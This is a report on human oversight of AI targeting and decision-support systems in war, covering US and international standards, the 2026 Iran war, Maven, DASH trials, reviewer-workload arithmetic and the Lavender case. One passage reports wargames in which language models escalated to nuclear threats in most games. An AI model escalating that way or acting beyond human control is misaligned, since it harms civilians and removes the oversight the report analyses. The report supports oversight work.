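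The UN draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which seems to be a compromise. It combines "judgment", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and lets the required amount vary with the situation. Drafts that circulated in 2025 linked the phrase to practical limits, such as limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on where and for how long it may operate. People could therefore meet the standard partly by setting such limits beforehand.

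The differences show up best in cases. The table gives a reasonable reading of each phrase, since no court has applied any of them.

| Case | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate human judgment and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer signs a nomination after an hour with the footage and the patrol reports | Met | Met | Met |
| Officer signs it after five seconds, having read only the model's summary | Arguably met, if the system let her look further | Not met, for lack of information and time | Doubtful |
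| Ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it | Met | Probably met, because the task is narrow | Met, given limits on target, place and time |
| Munition with no link home searches a wide area all day for any launcher | Possible, with approval from senior officials | Not met | Depends on how tight the limits are |

Language models make the second case common, and the American and the campaigners' standards give nearly opposite answers to it. Neither the directive nor the UN text was written for this case, since a person formally chose the target. Article 36's list is not binding, but it is the most useful of the three for someone overseeing a system that makes recommendations, because the overseer can check each item by watching people work.

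### Does the directive cover a model that only recommends targets?

Two parts of the directive suggest different answers about whether it covers targeting models. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or prioritise selected ones, provided that an operator still decides which to engage. A targeting model performs these functions, so coverage depends on whether the model is part of a weapon system. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary, which describes a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient.

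The Department of Defense's requirements for weapon systems probably do not cover a model in a headquarters that reads reports and drafts nominations for many different units, because a rocket battery can fire without it. They would probably cover the same model if engineers built it into the launcher's fire-control software. The department would then require realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". That last requirement would be hard for any current language model to satisfy.

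Maven falls between these cases. It is used in a headquarters to propose targets, but it has also sent fire missions through the Army's artillery software. A lawyer could argue that this makes it equipment related to a weapon, or that it is a message system with a map, and the text doesn't settle which is right.

The directive's strictest check does not apply to systems that make recommendations, even when the directive covers them. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. A provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive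 3000.09* would add to the US Code a duty to give notice of such waivers.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the operator chose. Under the directive, an operator selects a target by picking an individual object or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not by picking a type of tank. An officer who approves "any launcher of this model in the valley" has therefore not selected targets, and a weapon that searches for those launchers is autonomous. Overseers should watch for this when approvals begin to cover categories, because the paperwork may still describe the system as semi-autonomous.

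Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. It lays out how to get approval for weapons that have no human in the loop, yet a Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under it, a human operator "has always been in the loop". When the directive was released in 2023, Breaking Defense carried a comment that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks it was meant to address.

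There is a case for leaving advisory software out of the directive, which exists to prevent unintended engagements by weapons. Staffs have always used maps, databases and spreadsheets that nobody put through weapons testing. But unlike those tools, a language model can write the argument for a strike. Wood and colleagues worry that tools that make recommendations let people hand over the weighty part of a decision while appearing to keep it, and the directive doesn't cover such tools.

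For such software, the United States has only softer guidance, namely ethical principles from 2020, under which personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a 2021 memo with six tenets of responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, but four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing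 shortage is harder to discount, with only three of ten authorized posts filled in the division that helps to teach the guidelines.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual for how US forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", towards ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

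This use of "in the loop" is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that a person approve the action. If a human has to initiate the action, a nomination that a model drafts and an officer signs is hard to fit under the chapter's description of current practice, because the model started it. For targeting staffs, the change the chapter describes may be smaller than it looks, and some may already work this way.

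The same document warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts at automation notes that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for compliance with the law of war. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide any. It also suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing data from several platforms, but this helps only if the data wasn't all interpreted by the same model first.

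NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg the revision came from a multi-year process, and that a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Because this assurance applies only to critical decisions, someone has to decide which ones are critical, and ranking a list of nominations may not count.

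On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The memorandum says competitors use AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but it sets no standard of its own for human judgment over the use of force. Its closest requirement is that AI be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet that requirement, and so, on a literal reading, could someone who learns of a bad strike the next day and changes a setting.

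EPIC (2026) accused the White House of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of rewriting the directive hurriedly, especially if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The questions his office published included how a new directive would prevent AI-enabled systems from killing American troops by mistake. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated, not replaced.

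The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of a revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a detailed report on the Pentagon's planned headquarters for drone warfare, doesn't mention one, although the new command is due to start work by October 2027 and would presumably operate under it. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. An overseer inside the department should ask which version is in force before auditing against it, while everyone else has to work from the 2023 text.

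Procedures can also change while the standard stays the same. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reposted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to finish legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the information they need. An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to a task force. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on using the weapons, and quick approval is easier to defend for shooting down drones than for striking people. But if refusing a request takes more work than approving it, some reviewers will approve too often.

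### A supplier's attempt to set limits by contract

Anthropic tried to restrict some of what law and policy left open through its contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, The Straits Times reports. The Pentagon holds that existing law is enough. It told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use belongs to the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

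There are serious arguments for and against letting a supplier restrict military use of its model by contract. The supplier knows better than its customer where the model fails, and where the law sets no limit, a contract may be the only enforceable one. But voters can't remove a company's executives, and a commander could discover during an operation that the vendor disagrees with her about what counts as autonomous.

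The June memorandum favors the government's position. It orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products. This reading goes slightly beyond the text, which concerns the power to interfere with a system and doesn't explicitly mention usage terms, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on that difference.

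By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The ruling makes the company's limits on use a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from other suppliers and has been doing so. It does not settle whether those limits were wise.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon matters less for the oversight of targeting software than its publicity suggests. Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that act without a human's final decision, which are roughly the weapons subject to the strictest review under the directive. Even if the Pentagon had accepted every term, a model could still have ranked hundreds of targets for an officer to approve in seconds.

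### The Geneva mandate and the summits

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Their review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*) and ended with a compromise early on 21 November.

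According to Anews, a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and a binding protocol is one possibility. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding text was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed chance to start negotiating a treaty. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others.

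The Red Cross also pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to support a call to negotiate an instrument. Opposition has come mainly from countries that are building the weapons. In 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed ten countries that had consistently resisted a binding treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. Positions may have changed since, but the mandate postpones the question of whether an instrument would be legally binding, as one would expect if some of those states still objected.

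Whatever the experts produce will probably not cover decision-support software. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so even a binding protocol would not apply to a model that writes nominations.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has produced the broadest international guidance. It began in The Hague in 2023 and covers military AI in general, including advisory tools. About sixty states, including the United States but not China, endorsed its voluntary "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. The United States and China, whose militaries matter most to this guidance, did not join the closing declaration of the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

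### A British rule and a nuclear exception

Britain has written rules that cover advisory systems as well as weapons. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, applies to AI across British defence. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI and to assess ethical risks over a system's whole life. If a British headquarters adopts a model to draft courses of action, an overseer therefore has a named person to go to. British policy is no more exact than American policy about how much human involvement is required. It asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" and leaves commanders and officials to work out how much that is.

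Nuclear weapons are the one area where rival powers have agreed on a specific need for human control. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president who personally gave the order based on a warning that software had assembled and summarised would still comply.

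A framework issued with the Biden administration's 2024 security memorandum barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, which covers the warning as well as the launch. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", a phrase that appears to include the framework. Congress had separately made it US policy, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. That policy protects the execution of an order but does much less to protect the information on which the president bases it.

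## What speed gains and which decisions need it

Extra speed helps a great deal in some decisions and not at all in others. The law requires less checking when time is short, so an overseer has to find out how much time a decision actually allows and whether the enemy or her own headquarters set the limit.

### Why armed forces want a faster loop

The case for speed is strongest when a weapon is already in the air. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first days of the 2026 war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that at least seven American troops had died by 11 March, some of them in a drone attack on a site in Kuwait. A crew with seconds to react can't consult a staff, which is why the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have, since the 1980s, been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically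 once operators switch that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

Commanders have only minutes to decide whether to strike a moving target. If a lorry under trees is a rocket launcher, it can fire and drive off while a slow staff is still discussing what it is, and its rockets can hit people whom a faster strike could have protected. Eleven days into the war, Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. Iran may have been holding missiles back, but if quick strikes on launchers caused even part of that fall, they saved lives.

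Speed also matters because the enemy is trying to be fast. Annett expects differences in the quality and speed of decision-making to prove decisive. Even a War on the Rocks essay that argues for stronger oversight accepts that a military has to at least match its adversaries' capabilities.

Slow work can also be bad work, which critics of speed tend to overlook. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Software that speeds up collection could give them more time to think. Slow plans can also be out of date by the time they are carried out. American air campaigns run on a 72-hour planning cycle that locks the target list 36 hours before the aircraft fly, and a family can move into a building in that time.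 With a shorter cycle, staff could check the building closer to the strike.

Language models contribute little to the most urgent of these cases. Patriot and Aegis worked with 1980s software, and when a missile is seconds away, operators have no time to read an assessment of enemy intentions. A model that drafts options speeds up decisions that take minutes, hours or days, so a force has to justify using it by the benefit of making those decisions faster.

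### Measured gains

The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH 2, held over two weeks in August 2025, the task was to plan strikes on a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* summarises a speech in which Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that a staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The headline figure of 400 times faster comes from comparing the time per option, which was about 320 seconds for the staff and 0.8 seconds for the software.

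The general added that the software's options were not necessarily fully viable, but the Pentagon officially reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reported that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read.

In DASH 3, six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce options, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options met the same standard.

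This compares the best machine with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that "at least one" of the algorithms beat the humans on both speed and errors, which leaves open how the others did. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, doesn't give the number of problems or explain how the judges scored validity. The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so the organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. One participant, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. Henley doesn't say how long it took to finish these plans or which tools used language models. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the gap between 48% and 97% makes it hard to argue that a slower human plan is always safer.

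The best-known field evidence comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in exercises ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The study draws on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and on observation of one exercise.

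The corps matched the older cell's performance with fewer staff but did not exceed it. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and Probasco wrote to explain how the army developed Maven, not to test its accuracy. A cell of 20 also has fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong. Army leaders hope to increase the pace to 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target.

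Larger claims deserve less weight. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but it gives no method for either figure. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. If so, each planner now plans at least 1,300 times as many targets a week. He also said that the software makes American service members 50 times more productive than the adversary (Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*).

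### The tempo of the Iran war

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February (Defense One, 2026). The command's later counts come from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*. The last count is from the White House, as reported in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The daily rates below are approximate because several counts are minimums.

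| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Daily rate since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 |
| About 100 hours | Close to 2,000 | 350 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 450 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | 280 |

The pace fell by about three-quarters on the second day, which suggests that the opening total depended heavily on preparation. Caine called the operation the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The anonymous accounts that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets before the war are compatible with this, because the software could have added to an existing list or reordered it. No public source shows how many of the first 1,000 targets were first suggested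 by software. CSIS nevertheless calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain the baseline.

AI may have mattered more once the prepared list ran down. Klare writes that the combined system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said in that statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably cover different steps, and the second sounds closer to a whole loop. Breaking Defense reports that users processed 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, which indicates heavy use but doesn't show its purpose. The Pentagon and Palantir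 declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

The tempo didn't settle the war either. On 11 March, after about 5,500 strikes, President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces then struck another 7,500 targets by early April. In July, Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war is poor evidence that tempo decides wars, but it doesn't prove that speed was a mistake, because a slower campaign might have achieved no more.

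### Orientation, escalation and the volume of errors

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) interprets Boyd, whom advocates of speed usually cite, as putting more weight on orientation than on pace, because orientation shapes what people observe, how they decide and how they act. A force that misreads the situation therefore gains nothing by repeating the loop sooner. Boyd also held that cycles should lengthen with rank, so that fast units work within "the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels". For example, a battery might complete its loop every ten minutes, within a brigade plan that changes daily and government aims that change over months. If the battery's actions change the war faster than the government can reconsider its aims, the government ends up reacting to what its own army has done.

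Parts of Johnson's article are dated because they rest on what machine learning could not do in 2022, but its point about rhythm does not depend on how good the software is.

The danger grows when both sides speed up. Suppose one country's software classifies a neighbour's exercise as preparation for an attack, and its army disperses its launchers within minutes. The neighbour's software detects the dispersal and recommends a higher alert, which the first country's software then reports as confirmation. Each step is defensible, but by the time the two leaders are briefed, their forces have already responded to each other several times and a crisis is under way. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, describes a real case that started with similar ambiguity, when Taiwan reported heavy Chinese air and naval activity that could have been a political signal, coercion or preparation for war.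 Leaders often receive a warning before they understand what is happening, and they may feel pressure to act in the meantime. The Global Challenges Foundation fears that this pressure could lead leaders of nuclear powers to feel compelled to authorise responses in advance.

The evidence for the worry about how little time people have is mostly reasoning, while wargames between language models test what the models choose. In a King's College London study, three language models played out nuclear crises and made nuclear threats in 95% of the games, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*. The article opens with the much stronger claim that the models launched strikes. A critic in War on the Rocks (2026) objects that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that humans control. League and Dawson (2026), who ran a similar wargame,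 say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows where the models' escalation comes from.

Faster analysis could calm a crisis. If software delivers an accurate picture in five minutes instead of an hour, leaders gain 55 minutes to think, as long as their forces don't use that time to act sooner.

More strikes also mean more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of strikes are mistakes. A force that strikes ten targets a day makes one mistake every ten days, while a force that strikes 340 a day, roughly the average in Iran, makes more than three a day. The faster force also strikes more targets before it discovers a mistake. If it takes a week to establish that a strike hit the wrong building, the slower force has struck 70 more targets on the same assumptions, and the faster one almost 2,400. Larry Lewis, a former US government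 adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up this type of error.

The school at Minab, which US forces hit on the first day, may be a case of this. The strike killed 156 civilians according to O'Connor and more than 170 people according to Klare. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to another Defense One (2026) article, the strike indicates that Maven moves targeting faster than people can validate its steps. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. The outdated record predated the war, so AI need not have created the error, but a campaign that works through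 1,000 targets in a day gives staff less chance to find such records before a strike.

### A loop of 100 minutes

Faster drafting shifts the pressure to whoever checks the drafts. In a hypothetical example, planners spend 60 minutes drafting options, a reviewer spends 30 minutes checking them, and a unit takes 10 minutes to carry out the chosen one. A language model then makes drafting ten times faster.

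| Stage | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 60 | 6 |
| Review | 30 | 30 |
| Execution | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |
| Review as a share of the total | 30% | 65% |

The whole loop is only 2.2 times faster, and it would still take 40 minutes even if drafting were instant. The review still takes 30 minutes, which is now about two-thirds of the total. Before, a commander who wanted a faster loop would have shortened drafting first, because halving it saved 30 minutes while halving the review saved 15. Now halving the drafting time saves only 3 minutes, while halving the review still saves 15.

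A steady stream of cases makes this worse. The planners used to finish one draft an hour, so a reviewer who needed 30 minutes for each had half her time free. The model can finish ten an hour, but she can review only two, so 64 drafts are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The force can assign four more reviewers, slow the model down or let her spend six minutes on each draft. Only the last option needs no extra staff and gives up no speed, so it tends to happen without anyone deciding on it.

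Extra options can cancel the gain. If the 30-minute review covered three options, she spent ten minutes on each. Suppose the model drafts ten options, as the software did in DASH 2. If she still spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 100 minutes and the loop takes 116, longer than before the force bought the software.

The hour that planners used to spend drafting also included some checking, because planners who work through the reports themselves notice when something doesn't fit. If checking took 20 of those 60 minutes, the force could give the reviewer that time. The loop would then take 66 minutes, still a third less than before.

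Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco favour wider use of such software, but one risk they list is pressure to cut more people and time from the process, because AI speeds up some steps more than others. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who become the bottleneck will bundle decisions, defer too readily to the machine or change its settings without permission. An overseer can look for early signs of this, such as a growing backlog or reviews that get shorter after a software upgrade even though the cases are no simpler.

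### Sorting decisions by the time they allow

How fast a decision should be made depends on how long it can wait before the delay does damage, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much harm it would do if wrong.

| Decision | Time available | Reversible? | Harm if wrong | Where speed helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds | No | A wasted interceptor, or everyone aboard an airliner | In firing, within limits that people set beforehand |
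| Planned strike on a building | Hours to months | Until the weapon is on its way | Everyone inside and nearby | In collecting and updating evidence |
| Widening a war | Usually days | Hardly | No clear upper limit | In informing leaders early |

More review is worthwhile when it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose another hour of checking would cut the chance that a building is full of civilians from 5% to 1%, and 40 people would die in a mistaken strike. The extra hour would save 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 lives on average. If the building will still be there tomorrow and threatens nobody today, waiting does no harm and the staff should keep checking. If a launcher beside it has a 50% chance of killing ten soldiers within that hour, waiting leads to five deaths on average. On these numbers alone, waiting does more harm than it prevents, though the attack must still be lawful.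 Nobody knows such figures precisely, but estimating them forces staff to state how much harm they expect from the delay.

In missile defence, people have to exercise their judgment before the attack, when they decide where and when to switch on the automatic mode. A wrong shot mostly wastes an interceptor over a military base under rocket fire, but it can be catastrophic near an air route. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, but its captain gave the order, and O'Connor notes that investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Human approval within a few minutes did not prevent the shootdown, so limits on where a system may fire matter more than last-second approval.

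The deadline for a planned strike on a building often comes from the force's own schedule. Nothing about the school at Minab required a decision in seconds, because the building had stood behind its own fence for more than nine years. In that time, software could have compared old records with new images. An overseer should ask what set each deadline, because the commander can move one that comes from a planning cycle or a daily quota of targets.

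Decisions to widen a war need the most time, and they can look like ordinary strikes. The more than 1,000 targets counted on the first day included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose death counts the same in that total as the loss of a radar station. War on the Rocks describes a harder case, in which a militant commander is about to leave a known compound while secretly discussing a ceasefire. The strike would be lawful and the chance may not return, but killing him would almost certainly end the talks. The time pressure is real, but a wrong decision to strike could still do far more harm than letting him go. The targeting staff and their software probably don't know about the talks. A force therefore needs to list in advance the kinds of target to take out of the fast queue, starting with political and senior military leaders, and send them to someone who would know about such talks.

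## Working out whether reviewers have enough time

After the most serious targets are taken out of the fast queue, someone still has to approve each target on a long list of ordinary ones. An overseer can use simple arithmetic to work out whether those approvals can be more than a formality. She needs to know how many recommendations arrive, how many minutes a proper review takes, what share are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers miss. She should be able to get the first number from the system's logs, but someone has to measure the last two deliberately.

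### Hours of review

The first calculation gives the amount of work:

Reviewer-hours = recommendations × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, about the number of targets US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. All the inputs in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the method easy to follow.

| Assumed time per review | Reviewer-hours | People on duty if they never pause | People on duty if each is busy 80% of the time |
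|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 9 |

The 80% allows for meals, handovers and moments when no case is waiting. Keeping nine reviewers on duty around the clock takes 27 eight-hour shifts a day, so the force needs 38 reviewers if each works five days a week. If it assigns only one reviewer to each shift, it has in effect chosen to limit each review to less than half a minute.

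Daily averages also hide surges. If 400 of the 1,000 recommendations arrive within four hours, nine reviewers working at the same rate finish about 170 of them, leaving 230 waiting. Even if the other 600 arrive evenly over the rest of the day, the reviewers need about another 17 hours to clear the backlog. A team that looks large enough judging by the daily average can therefore be under pressure to rush its reviews for most of the day.

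Real volumes may be higher. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, as summarised by GZERO Media (2026), says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. It is unclear what "process" covers, and not every target would need a separate approval. If they all did, ten-minute reviews would take 833 hours a day and require 44 people on duty.

Manson thinks that the ability to verify or cross-check is "quietly eroding". CSIS, however, thinks Maven can speed up targeting decisions without a loss of rigour, and notes that users can validate the labels the AI applies. CSIS could be right about a headquarters that uses some of the time it saves for checking. To find out, an overseer would need to know how many minutes people spend on each target.

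### Errors that pass and targets that are lost

The second calculation estimates how many mistakes get through:

Errors that pass = recommendations × error share × share of errors missed

If 10% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, there are 100 errors. Reviewers who catch 20% of these errors let 80 through, while those who catch 80% let 20 through.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject correct recommendations. If they wrongly reject a launcher as a target, it may fire on someone that night. The table compares a hurried team with a careful one, on the further assumptions that the hurried team spends 20 seconds on each case and rejects 1% of correct recommendations, while the careful team spends ten minutes and rejects 5%.

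| | Hurried team | Careful team |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-hours | 5.6 | 167 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 80 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 9 | 45 |
| Total approved | 971 | 875 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 8.2% | 2.3% |

The careful team approves 60 fewer wrong targets, but it works 161 more hours and rejects 36 more correct ones. That is about 2.7 more hours of work and 0.6 more correct targets rejected for each extra error caught. Few people would object to this trade-off for strikes on buildings with families inside. A reviewer can also avoid rejecting some correct targets by holding doubtful cases and asking for another look from a drone, if the target will still be there afterwards.

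The result depends heavily on the share of recommendations that are wrong. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts managed about 84%. The error share may be lower for finished target recommendations, because analysts may correct a wrong label before anyone nominates the object, and the software may have improved since. But if 40% of the recommendations were wrong, the hurried team would approve 320 wrong targets instead of 80. Because human analysts also misidentify objects, a reviewer who looks at the same image will probably sometimes repeat the software's error, however long she has.

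The first precaution in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), a legal analysis of the duty to verify targets, is to establish the system's rate of false positives, meaning civilians or civilian objects that it classifies as targets. Without that rate, commanders can't tell how many errors the reviewers have to find.

### Lavender and the Gospel

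The most detailed claims about review times in a real war concern two Israeli systems. Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, starts from people the army already suspects, learns their characteristics and searches the rest of the population for similar people. It thinks the Gospel probably works the same way. Neither system is known to be a language model, but any software that produces recommendations faster than people can check them creates the same workload problem.

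For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war. Four said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The sources said the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

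One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." The check was whether the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women fighters. Expected civilian harm was then examined separately. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports from several sources that, before the war, officers discussed whether an individual was a legitimate target and a legal adviser then signed off the decision.

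On these figures, checking the whole list took about 206 hours, while ten minutes per name would have taken almost 6,200. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. By checking that the target was male, reviewers could catch a woman on the list but not a civilian man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a Hamas member had passed to a son, a brother or some other man, so a male voice did not show that the speaker was the Hamas member. If B. had spent ten minutes confirming that the voice was male, he would have missed the same people. More time reduces errors only if reviewers use it to examine evidence that could show the recommendation is wrong.

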